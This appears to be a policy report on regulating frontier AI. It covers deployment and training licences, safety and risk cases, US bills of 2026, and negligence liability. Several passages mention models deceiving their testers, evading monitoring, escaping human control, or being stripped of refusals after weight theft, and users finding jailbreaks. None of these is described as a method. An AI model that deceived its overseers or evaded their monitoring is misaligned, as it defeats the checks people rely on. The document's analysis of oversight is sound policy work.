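The model that finds software flaws would probably belong in the third row. The regulator might license it only for use by verified security firms, on condition that the developer reports any new jailbreak.

The licence would expire at the end of the deployment window, and the developer would need a new assessment to extend it. Revoking it earlier works fairly well for an online service, which the developer can switch off, but does little once the weights are public, so approval of an open release is effectively final. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted them on several websites within a week.

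### Reactors and oil platforms

Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore installations already license this way. According to Buhl and colleagues, nuclear regulators commonly give guidance and comment on early drafts, so applicants can learn that their argument is weak while they can still change the design.

These precedents show that a government can make an acceptable safety argument a condition of operating. They are weaker evidence that reviewers could assess such arguments for AI. An oil platform stays in one place and does the same job for many years, so its operator can tolerate a long review. A language model may have millions of users who use it for purposes nobody has listed, and its developer may replace it within months. Buhl and colleagues accept that this range of uses makes safety hard to establish. They suggest that developers of more capable systems may have to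 write safety cases for particular applications instead of for general release.

### When a licence would be justified

"Frontier AI Regulation" had 24 contributors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but not all of them necessarily agreed with the whole paper. Anderljung and colleagues start from three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of widely available models, and capabilities spread quickly to other developers and users. They then consider three ways to get developers to follow safety standards.

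Anderljung and colleagues think self-regulation, including voluntary certification, is worth starting early because it builds the expertise and auditing bodies that later laws would need, but they expect it to be insufficient for frontier models. A supervisory authority could go further by investigating companies, publicising their violations, fining them and, in the worst cases, barring them from the market. It would penalise violations only after they had happened, whereas licensing is meant to prevent them. A developer would get and keep a deployment licence by demonstrating that it complied with a set of safety standards. They also consider licences for development.

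The proposed standards require developers to assess risks thoroughly, let outside experts examine the model, base deployment decisions on the assessed risk and respond to new information. A safety case would add an explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anderljung and colleagues had considerable reservations about licensing and wanted to reserve it for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and other approaches seem inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the danger. Regulating too early might also entrench immature practices or hamper research on making AI reliable and safe, which would worsen the problem it was meant to solve. They therefore wanted governments to invest in standards, tests and expert staff in the near term.

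By late 2026 the condition about large-scale harm seemed to be met for cyberattacks, given what OpenAI had said about its Astra models. It was harder to say that other approaches were inadequate, because most were so new. New York's law, for example, had not yet taken effect.

*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that the size of the possible harm is itself a reason to regulate in advance. Insurance and compensation funds work only if someone can pay for the damage afterwards, and nobody can pay for a catastrophe. This is a good reason to prefer prevention for the worst outcomes, but it does not show that a regulator could recognise a dangerous model in time.

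### The comparison with medicine

Many advocates of licensing take the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop examine the comparison in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), for which they interviewed 20 experts. They draw more on the FDA's oversight of Class III medical devices, the highest-risk category, than on its approval of drugs. They conclude that foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, are at least as complex as these devices and may be as dangerous.

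The FDA approves products at several stages, such as before a company tests a product on people and again before selling it. At each stage the company must show that the product is safe and that it works. The FDA and the company also agree in advance on how the company will run its tests. AI safety cases could benefit from this practice, because a developer that chooses its own tests can run several and build its argument on the most favorable one. This is much harder if the regulator approved the test plan beforehand.

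Stein and Dunlop recommend an approval gate for foundation models, with compulsory outside audits, and a second gate for applications in high-risk fields. The law would require developers to restrict, suspend or retire a model that later proved harmful. They recognise that the FDA judges medical devices in narrow settings, whereas a foundation model has many uses and may have unexpected abilities.

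The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* argues that FDA-style approval is best suited to finished applications, and that listing the possible harms of a base model in advance may be intractable. Financial regulation, which addresses systemic risk, might be a better guide for base models.

Whether approval works better for models or for their applications depends on the harm. A health regulator can test whether a diagnostic tool misses tumours more easily than someone examining the underlying model can. But requiring approval only for applications would miss deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, because attackers would not seek approval. Reviewing models could catch such misuse, and the reviewers' task would be more manageable if the safety case covered only catastrophic outcomes, since there are fewer of those to list. Health and employment regulators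 could handle errors in diagnosis and hiring.

### How to judge an application

Clymer and colleagues make five recommendations to companies and regulators that use safety cases, all of which could apply to a licence. One is to tolerate less risk as the possible harm gets worse. They reproduce a matrix from aviation, with five levels of severity and five of probability, in which a minor outcome can be acceptable when an equally likely catastrophic one is not. For AI, the harms might range from 10 to 100 deaths up to humanity's total loss of power.

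Clymer and colleagues do not give a formula for lowering the probability limit as the number of deaths rises. One simple option is to keep the expected number of deaths constant. If the limit for an event that kills 1,000 people is 0.1%, the expected number of deaths is one, so the limit for an event that kills a million people would be one in a million. A regulator could reasonably set stricter limits for irreversible outcomes.

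The regulator also has to consider how many licences it will issue, because a risk limit that looks strict for one company may be lax for the industry as a whole. If five developers each hold one-year licences for ten years, there are 50 deployment windows. If each window carries an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%.

Clymer and colleagues also want regulators to publish guidance on how they will assess safety cases, as Britain's nuclear regulator does in its Safety Assessment Principles. Developers would then know what evidence to collect, and outside experts could object to a bad criterion before anyone relied on it.

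Clymer and colleagues would turn the guidance into hard standards where possible. In aviation, a navigation system must locate the aircraft to within 10 nautical miles with a specified reliability. For AI, they cite Anthropic's commitment to take specific measures to secure a model's weights if the model can survive and replicate on the internet. The reasoning is that a model is probably safe if it cannot replicate by itself, or if its weights are secure and the company monitors its actions on the servers well enough. They want regulators to state such reasoning alongside each standard. If researchers later found that models could evade the monitoring, everyone would know which standard to reconsider.

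Their fourth recommendation is to continue auditing after approval and to revoke approval immediately if new evidence invalidates the safety case. They think this matters particularly for AI because users may discover new jailbreaks and a model that keeps learning during use may acquire dangerous knowledge.

### Omissions and the risk case

The remaining recommendation, the risk case, addresses an old criticism of safety cases in other industries. In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, observed that safety arguments often leave out important considerations or possible causes of harm, and that evaluators may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave had expressed a similar concern in his 2009 review of the Nimrod crash.

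The writer of a safety case tends to look for evidence that the system is safe. The reviewer then checks the claims in the case, and may correctly confirm all of them but miss a danger that the writer did not mention. Requiring a licence makes the writer's confirmation bias worse, because the developer cannot sell the model until the reviewer is satisfied.

Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" so that evaluators would concentrate on how the system might fail. Clymer and colleagues would keep the safety case and have outside experts make an opposing risk case, putting the AI system "on trial". Ideally, the two sides would exchange several rounds of argument and meet in person.

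Clymer and colleagues partly model these meetings on the FDA's advisory committees, which include outside experts, often let members of the public take part, keep discussions on the public record unless they involve sensitive intellectual property, and hold a formal vote. To ensure that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case, the regulator could fund the groups that write them.

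The risk case counters confirmation bias well, since its writers succeed by finding faults, but it is less effective against omissions. If the developer's team and the outside team each overlook one in five of the serious ways a model could cause harm, and their omissions are unrelated, both will miss only one in twenty-five. But if both teams trained at the same few companies and start from the same published list of threats, the figure could remain close to one in five. A regulator should therefore want some risk case writers from outside AI, such as virologists, bank security staff or accident investigators. They would also need nearly as much access to the model as the developer's own team.

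The comparison with a trial could mislead the decision-makers, because a criminal defendant goes free if the prosecution fails to prove its case. In licensing, the developer bears the burden of proof, so the regulator should refuse a licence if the safety case is unconvincing, even if the risk case is unconvincing too. A committee may find this hard to remember after watching an outside team spend a month failing to break a safeguard.

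A regulator that receives a risk case still needs competent reviewers, because someone has to decide between the risk case and the safety case, which are both technical arguments written to persuade. This should still be easier than reviewing a safety case alone, because the risk case directs reviewers' attention to particular premises.

### Delay, capture and large companies

A slow licensing process can do harm because nobody benefits from a model while the regulator reviews it, including people who would use it to make other systems safer. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a commentary opposed to FDA-style approval, says it is reasonable to give cybersecurity defenders early access to powerful new tools. A licence could allow this by approving release to a small group of defenders first and to the public later. The regulator could also save time by reading draft safety cases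 during development, as nuclear regulators do.

A legislature can also set a deadline for the regulator's decision, but then has to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. If the developer may go ahead, an understaffed regulator will let through models it has not finished reviewing, but if the developer must wait, the regulator has less reason to hurry. For a model that may be very dangerous, the developer should probably have to wait, because a late approval does less harm than a mistaken one. It is then essential that the regulator has enough money to finish its reviews on time.

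Regulatory capture is a risk because the regulator needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it regulates. Anderljung and colleagues suggest consulting a wide range of interest groups, relying on independent experts, rotating staff between roles and making officials wait before taking industry jobs. The Ada Lovelace Institute would charge developers compulsory fees so that the regulator could hire outside evaluators itself. The institute wants the regulator's funding to be at least comparable to that of other safety regulators. It notes that Britain's civil aviation regulator had revenue of £140 million and over 1,000 staff, and its nuclear regulator about £90 million and 700 staff. These measures would help, though long waiting periods may deter the experts the regulator most needs.

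A regulator could also be too hostile to a company, or face political pressure to refuse it a licence. The same openness that guards against leniency would make either problem harder to hide, and Buhl and colleagues also suggest an appeals process.

Licensing may also entrench the largest developers. If an application costs $20 million, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1% of it, while one with revenue of $100 million spends 20%. The large company also has other products to sell while it waits for approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements and help with compliance for smaller companies with fewer users, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies. Subsidies seem safer, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. Since training a frontier model is so expensive, the cost of an application may matter less to frontier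 developers than to most start-ups. A licensing requirement that covered weaker models would reduce competition much more.

In the United States, a licensing law might also face a constitutional challenge. "An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe" argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech resembles an unconstitutional prior restraint, which is a government ban on speech before it occurs. A law limited to capabilities such as building weapons or breaking into computers would probably be easier to defend than one that covered chatbot output about politics.

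### The law in late 2026

By late 2026 neither the United States, the European Union nor Britain required a frontier developer to have a safety case approved before release. In the EU, providers following the code of practice submit a justification to the AI Office but do not need its approval, and Britain's AISI cannot block a release. In China, rules from 2023 require companies to complete a security assessment and register many public generative AI services, which in practice works much like prior approval. But the process mainly concerns the content the services produce and does not require a safety case against catastrophic risk.

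The American position was confusing. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported doubts about whether the framework was truly voluntary. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system and noted that the administration had not published the framework or made clear which models it covered.

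The US government had also shown that it could stop a model without a licensing law. Anthropic said US export controls halted access to two of its models on 12 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Export controls can keep a model off the market, but they do not set a safety standard or a procedure for showing that a developer has met it.

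The proposal closest to a deployment licence was the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. Before releasing or substantially modifying a covered model, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk's account does not mention a safety case, and the NSA would be responsible for identifying the model's dangers.

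Other bills would let the government intervene without having to approve every release. The FRONTIER Act would let it halt the deployment of dangerous models. The bill would also require independent audits and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

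Anthropic's own draft bill would place the burden of proof on the government instead of the developer. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The draft would guard against arbitrary decisions, since no other department could suspend a model. But a developer could release a model even if nobody knew whether it was safe, whereas under licensing that uncertainty would be a reason to refuse permission.

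According to Tam's summary of American frontier AI rules, *United States*, none of these proposals had become law by late November. The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) thought that voters had given legislators a mandate to deal with AI, but that it was unclear how legislators would use it.

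## Regulatory approval before training

Some proposals would require developers to get approval before starting a large training run, so that the regulator could stop a dangerous model from being created instead of restricting who may use it. A regulator that licenses releases has no authority over a model until its developer wants to release it.

### Dangers that come before release

The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents, so a release licence could not have prevented it. A model's weights can also be stolen before release, and they may be worth stealing well before training ends. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model's weights take up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. A thief can ignore every condition in the release licence and retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

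Developers also use new models internally before selling them. A deployment licence could cover this use, but it would come too late to prevent harm during training or an early theft of the model. By then, a company may have spent $100 million on training, and it will probably fight harder for permission to use the model than a company that has only a plan. Officials may also find it harder to refuse.

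Another reason to require approval before training is that developers sometimes discover what a frontier model can do only during training, or long after release, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They want governments to be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, such as models that could escape human control. They also want governments to be ready to pause development when worrying capabilities appear, and to require security that can withstand state-backed hackers. They warn against burdening small, predictable models with bureaucracy. A revised version, published in *Science* in May 2024, added a section on safety cases and placed the burden of proof on developers.

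### Judging a model that does not exist

Reviewers can test a model before its release but not before it is trained, so a safety case for a training run has to rest on a forecast of the model's capabilities, a plan for handling them, and evidence from smaller or earlier models.

A developer might train several small models with the method it plans to use, measure their abilities, and extrapolate to the full-sized model. This works fairly well for general measures, such as how accurately a model predicts text, but less well for particular dangerous abilities. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and fails if the model gets any of them wrong. As the test models get larger, the chance of getting each step right rises from 70% to 80% to 90%. The chance of completing the attack is that figure to the 20th power, which rises from 0.08% to about 1% and then 12%. If the full-sized model gets each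 step right 97% of the time, it will complete the attack more than half the time.

A developer that counted only completed attacks by the two smallest models would have seen almost nothing. Counting individual steps would have given more warning, but only if the developer had thought of this kind of attack and known its steps.

The plan therefore has to cover what the developer will do if the forecast is wrong. A regulator could approve a run in stages. For example, it could first approve up to a tenth of the planned computation, then let the developer continue only if tests on the partly trained model matched the forecast. The developer would still have to protect that model's weights and contain the model during the tests.

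The problem is smaller for reinforcement learning, because that stage starts from an existing model that reviewers can examine. It is also the stage for which OpenAI's 2026 guidelines call for safety cases. But the model may acquire new abilities and habits during the run, so reviewers would need more evidence than its behaviour beforehand.

### "Taking control"

The most restrictive of these proposals, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), appeared on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. Miotti and Wasil wanted governments to regulate how much computation developers may use, in order to prevent human extinction from AI. Both worked at the campaign group Control AI, and Miotti also worked at Conjecture, an AI company.

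One proposal had two thresholds. Below an unspecified "danger threshold", developers could continue as before. Above it, a developer would have to give a regulator affirmative evidence that its system kept the risk of extinction acceptably low. Above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 operations, companies could not train models at all. Only a new international institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could train them, in a secure facility and after its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence of safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

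Miotti and Wasil described 10^24 operations as around the size of ChatGPT. That figure is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of the one in New York's law, so a limit at that level would have barred companies from training any model large enough to reach either. They argued that AI systems already performed at human level on demanding exams, that some experts expected AGI within a few years, and that the vast majority of AI development needed far less computation.

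They suggested that a developer could provide affirmative evidence by showing, for example, that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, that it can keep a model from accessing a particular fact, or that a jailbreak would cost more than $100,000 to find. At a minimum, they wanted compelling evidence that the system will not deceive people on its own initiative. They called these criteria illustrative and admitted that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety.

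### Who has to prove what

Miotti and Wasil rejected the voluntary safety frameworks that companies were beginning to adopt, then often called responsible scaling policies. They mainly argued that these policies reverse the normal burden of proof in dangerous industries. A company following one in effect presumes that development is safe, and keeps building larger models until its tests find dangerous capabilities. Miotti and Wasil thought this self-defeating for extinction risks, because by the time tests find a dangerous capability, a model already has it.

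The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose experts put the chance that a planned run will lead to an AI-assisted biological attack at 5%, and that tests on smaller models would give a warning in 80% of the cases where an attack would follow and never give a false alarm. If the tests give no warning, the chance falls to about 1%. A developer that presumes safety may then begin the run, because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. If the developer instead had to show that the risk was below 1 in 100,000, the risk would be about a thousand times too high. To meet the limit by testing alone, the developer would need tests that missed only about one in 5,000 of the dangerous cases.

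Such tests would be very hard to build. Miotti and Wasil observe that capability evaluations depend on complete lists of dangerous scenarios and abilities, which nobody has. Their own scheme has the same problem, since a developer would probably rely on many of the same tests to show affirmative safety. But under their scheme, the developer would not get the benefit of the doubt when the tests were poor.

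The charge fairly describes a policy that lets a company continue once it passes a fixed set of tests. It applies less well to Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which includes an affirmative case. Miotti and Wasil also complained that scaling policies did not require companies to make concrete commitments. But a 2024 paper led by Wasil cites a concrete commitment in the Anthropic policy they had criticised, a promise not to develop certain dangerous models until their weights were secure against most thieves. Their complaint that nobody outside the company enforces such promises has held up better, since Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause.

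Bengio and colleagues, writing in the same month, were more open to voluntary policies. They asked companies to commit to taking specific safety measures if a model showed specific dangerous capabilities, and wanted outsiders to scrutinise these commitments. They saw the commitments as a stopgap until regulation arrived, whereas Miotti and Wasil feared that such commitments would let companies continue scaling indefinitely.

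### Thresholds set by the regulator

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) developed the idea of affirmative evidence further in *Affirmative safety*. They proposed that the regulator list the kinds of harm that concern it and set a maximum probability for each. The developer would then have to show that its activities keep the probability of each harm below the limit. This requirement would apply to development as well as deployment.

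Wasil and colleagues give 1 in 100,000 as an example limit for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. They use the same figure for cyberattacks, other major national security threats and widespread loss of control. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for large increases in discrimination and for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock or an unprecedented concentration of power. They say these figures are illustrations and do not rank the harms. The limit for biological weapons is a hundred times stricter than the example in "Safety Cases", an earlier paper that Joshua Clymer also led.

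The figures lack a time period. For a company that starts 20 training runs a year, a limit of 1 in 100,000 per run allows a yearly risk of about 1 in 5,000, which is 20 times what a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year allows.

The nuclear comparison in the two papers shows how much a threshold's wording matters. Miotti and Wasil report that the builder of an American reactor must show a chance of less than 0.1% that it will increase cancer risks for people living nearby. Wasil and colleagues explain in a footnote that the regulator's limit for reactor accidents is 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face. If people have a yearly risk of 5 in 10,000 of dying in other accidents, the limit is 5 in 10 million. Reading the 0.1% as a plain probability would allow 2,000 times as much risk.

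Wasil and colleagues divide the developer's evidence into technical and operational kinds. The technical evidence can concern a model's behaviour, its internal workings, or the process that produced it. Only some of this is available before a run:

| Evidence | Example in Wasil and colleagues | What the developer could offer before training |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | An expert checks whether a model that learned from a novice's feedback does the task correctly or only says what the novice wants to hear | Results from smaller or earlier models |
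| Internal workings | The developer picks out the deceptive models from a group of 100 that behave identically in the test | Results from smaller or earlier models |
| Training process | A mathematical proof that the process can produce only models with certain safety properties | The proof, if anyone can supply one |
| Operations | Security against theft, a strong safety culture, and a plan for emergencies | Direct evidence from inspecting the company |

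A proof of safety would suit approval before training best, since it would apply to the new model directly, but it is also the furthest from being usable. Wasil and colleagues hope that researchers will find a way to build powerful AI with such guarantees. They suggest that governments might then have to ensure that developers use that method for every model above a certain capability level. They also report that studies of models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

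Operational evidence is the easiest to get. Inspectors can interview staff, observe procedures and try to break into the company's systems, much as international teams already assess the safety culture of nuclear plants. Such checks could support an argument that nobody will steal the model's weights. They provide little evidence of whether the model will behave well, so a developer making an honest safety case in 2024 would have relied heavily on results from smaller models.

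To explain why those results call for caution, Wasil and colleagues quote Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Earlier flights had returned with unexpected damage to their seals, and Feynman argued that their safe return did not guarantee the safety of later flights unless engineers completely understood the cause of the damage. Similarly, a developer that sees a small model occasionally deceive its testers cannot assume that a larger one will do so just as rarely and harmlessly without knowing why the small model did it.

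### The Center for AI Policy's permits

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) proposed a complete bill for Congress that combined permits with hardware monitoring, civil liability, emergency powers and a new government office. Developers would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, holding a model's weights, and deployment. They would have had to apply again for each new model or substantial change, with a faster procedure for some uses. The blogger thezvi analysed the text in *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*.

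Officials would have scored each application and then made an overall judgement, using criteria that the bill mostly left to the new agency. Models trained with 10^24 operations would have counted as "medium-concern", a threshold that thezvi thought was too strict. Nobody could have got a permit for a model of extremely high concern, but the bill left the agency to decide where that category began. thezvi agreed with having the category if the limit was right, but worried that the agency could set it far too high or too low.

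The bill let developers appeal a decision, and it assigned judges to applications at random. thezvi argued that this kind of procedure makes sense when the main worry is punishing the innocent, but that here the worse mistake would be approving a dangerous model. This objection concerns the burden of proof, because a developer that bears it at the start may bear less of it on appeal. Some readers of the post had the opposite concern, and one complained that the agency could tighten the requirements almost at will but had to make formal findings before relaxing them.

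Critics also attacked the emergency powers. Green-Lowe, the Center's director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that these would lapse after two months without presidential approval, not after six as a critic had claimed. The forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) quotes a Politico Pro report that the bill had no sponsors in Congress when it came out.

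### The first version of SB 1047

In its original form, California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), would have required developers to consider safety before training a covered model. The bill mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models that developers could reasonably expect to perform about as well as those trained with that much computation in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill that February, told POLITICO that he wanted to act before it was too late, as legislators had failed to do with social media.

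The developer first had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later changes to the model. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon, or to cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

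Since the model did not exist yet, the bill allowed a developer to make the determination based on a forecast. The developer could do so if it expected the model to score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than another model that already had a determination, or than a smaller model that plainly had no hazardous capabilities. This is a simple inability argument, and it seems reasonable for a company catching up with its competitors, but a developer trying to build the world's best model could not use it.

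If a developer could not make the determination, it could often still train the model, but it first had to secure the weights, be able to shut the model down completely, and write a detailed safety protocol with tests that others could repeat. It could not begin training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, would use a hazardous capability to cause critical harm. After training, it had to test the model and reconsider the determination.

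The bill did not require a regulator to approve the developer's determination. The developer made it alone and certified its reasons to a new state office under penalty of perjury. The attorney general could sue over violations and seek up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer could not excuse a violation by relying on an unreasonable determination, such as one that overlooked a risk another developer had already identified. The bill therefore applied before training but worked more like a compliance duty than a licence. Executives would presumably take more care over a statement that could lead to a perjury charge than over an internal memo.

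An amended text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), made the determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". A later version, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to assess the risks after training instead.

### Computing power as a measure of danger

All these schemes except "Affirmative safety" use the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in a training run to decide which models to cover. In *Beyond FLOPs*, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn (2026) criticise this approach. A large model trained on weather data may be harmless, while a smaller one trained on virology may not be. Training methods also improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that took 10^24 operations to train in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10^23 in 2026.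 Miotti and Wasil recognised this and wanted MAGIC to keep updating its thresholds.

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, but less about what the model will be able to do. Large runs are also hard to hide because they need a lot of specialised hardware. The first version of SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. This applied to clusters that could theoretically perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 12 days, but one of 10^24 takes less than three hours. Enforcing a cap of 10^24 operations would therefore mean monitoring many more facilities and much shorter jobs.

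Developers might also split a training run across many sites. thezvi took this possibility seriously but expected such training to be inefficient for some time, at least for models large enough to be dangerous.

A poor measure does more harm in some schemes than in others. If crossing a threshold only requires the developer to write a safety case, the owner of the weather model loses some time and money and then gets approval. Under a cap, the owner has no chance to make that case. The objection is therefore serious for Miotti and Wasil's moratorium threshold and much weaker for their danger threshold, although either would miss a small but dangerous model. Legislators still use the measure to impose lighter duties. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the federal bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later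 substantial modifications as well as the original run.

### Whether the requirement amounts to a ban

A law that requires developers to show that a very capable model is safe before training it is in practice a ban if nobody knows how to show this. Miotti and Wasil hardly dispute this, but they argue that the lack of a method is itself alarming, and that in other dangerous industries a company that cannot show its risks are acceptable may not go ahead. By their reasoning, a regulator should not excuse an AI developer from the test because it is hard, just as it should not let a company run a reactor if the company cannot estimate the likelihood of a meltdown.

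This is a good answer to a developer who thinks the requirement is unfair, but a less convincing argument that the public would be better off. Reactor designers have established ways to estimate the chance of core damage, so when a regulator refuses one design, others are usually available. An AI developer may have no acceptable design for many years, and people would lose whatever the models could have done in medicine or science. A developer's inability to show safety is also stronger evidence that the science is immature than that the model is dangerous. Even if the real risk of a training run were one in a billion, the developer could not prove it in advance, and stopping the run would achieve very little.

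Much therefore depends on how dangerous someone thinks the next models are before seeing any evidence. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% will want to wait for better methods, especially since extinction cannot be undone, while someone who puts it at one in a million will not. The requirement could still allow some development, because a developer can argue fairly easily that a model will be safe if it is going to be weaker than many others that people have used for years without serious harm. The ban would apply to models more capable than any that exist, for which forecasts are also least reliable.

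Developers complain that stopping training would also stop safety research on the most capable models. Miotti and Wasil would let MAGIC do this research. But MAGIC would set the thresholds, run the only project above them, and help decide when the evidence for its own work was good enough. Companies also judge their own work now, though MAGIC would not face the same commercial pressure. MAGIC would also have a monopoly on the most powerful AI, and Wasil and colleagues later suggested limits for harms that include an unprecedented concentration of power.

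A reader of thezvi's post objected to the Center for AI Policy's bill, arguing that without a global agreement, some other country would build the dangerous system. In "Taking control", Miotti and Wasil addressed this problem by proposing that one major country act first and draft a treaty. They imagined that most of the major AI powers would sign it within a year of the Bletchley summit. Countries that joined would share in MAGIC's expertise, while those that refused could face sanctions and lose access to advanced chips.

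California, New York, Illinois and the EU all regulate frontier developers without requiring a regulator's approval before a training run. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that international meetings have turned from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, and that regulation of frontier models is converging on published safety frameworks. The Center for AI Policy also changed its approach, and its *Model Legislation* page describes the bill it proposed in April 2025 as establishing testing requirements.

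## Safety cases as evidence of reasonable care in liability law

People can sue a developer whose model injures them, even if the developer did not need permission to train or release it. The court may have to decide, years later, whether the developer took reasonable care. A safety case written at the time of release could help either side.

Buhl and colleagues briefly suggest combining safety cases with liability. In their example, a regulator looks back at a safety case to judge whether a developer was negligent in deploying a model. They discuss regulators, not private lawsuits, but a judge or jury would have to answer much the same question.

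### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence is part of tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network and wreck its equipment, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The hospital generally has to prove four things: the developer owed it a duty of care, the developer breached this duty by failing to take reasonable care, the breach caused the harm, and the law compensates harm of this kind.

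Under American law, everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). A developer owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have never used its products.

The criminal's involvement complicates the hospital's claim because courts now tend to excuse a defendant that could not have foreseen someone else misusing its product. A developer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack if its own safety case listed attacks on hospitals among the outcomes to prevent. But foreseeability is a flexible concept, and some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims about foreseeable misuse. Tort law also differs between American states, so the hospital might win in one and lose in another.

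A safety case matters most to the question of breach. Courts consider precedent and expert opinion, and usually treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. Following the standards helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win. If all the leading developers wrote safety cases, a competitor without one might have to explain why.

### Comparing a precaution with the harm it avoids

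Under the test for reasonable care that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is negligent if it omitted a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Courts seldom ask jurors to make this calculation, but it shows what kind of evidence is useful.

Suppose the developer estimated before release that there was a 2% chance each year of an attack like the one on the hospital, with damage of $500 million. It could have run a live monitor for $3 million a year. Whether it was careless to do without one depends on how many attacks the monitor would have stopped:

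| Share of attacks stopped | Expected harm avoided each year | Worth $3 million? | Would it probably have stopped this attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.02 × 0.75 × $500 million = $7.5 million | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | 0.02 × 0.40 × $500 million = $4 million | Yes | No |
| 20% | 0.02 × 0.20 × $500 million = $2 million | No | No |

The hospital has a good claim in the first case and a poor one in the third. In the second, the developer should have bought the monitor, but the hospital may still lose. A claimant normally has to show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm, and this monitor would have missed the attack 60% of the time. A regulator enforcing a duty to manage risk would not have to link the missing monitor to a particular attack.

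A safety case could supply the figures for such a comparison, but one written to meet a risk threshold may not show whether the developer was negligent. Suppose the threshold is a yearly risk of 1%, and the developer buys the best monitor, which reduces the risk to 0.5%. It then learns of a $100,000 repair that would lower the risk to 0.4%. The repair would avoid $500,000 of expected harm a year, so skipping it could be negligent even though the model is within the threshold. A developer could also exceed its threshold without being negligent, if every remaining precaution, including a delay, cost more than the harm it would prevent. To be useful in court, the safety case should therefore record which precautions the developer rejected and why.

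### Proof of diligence or of a known gap

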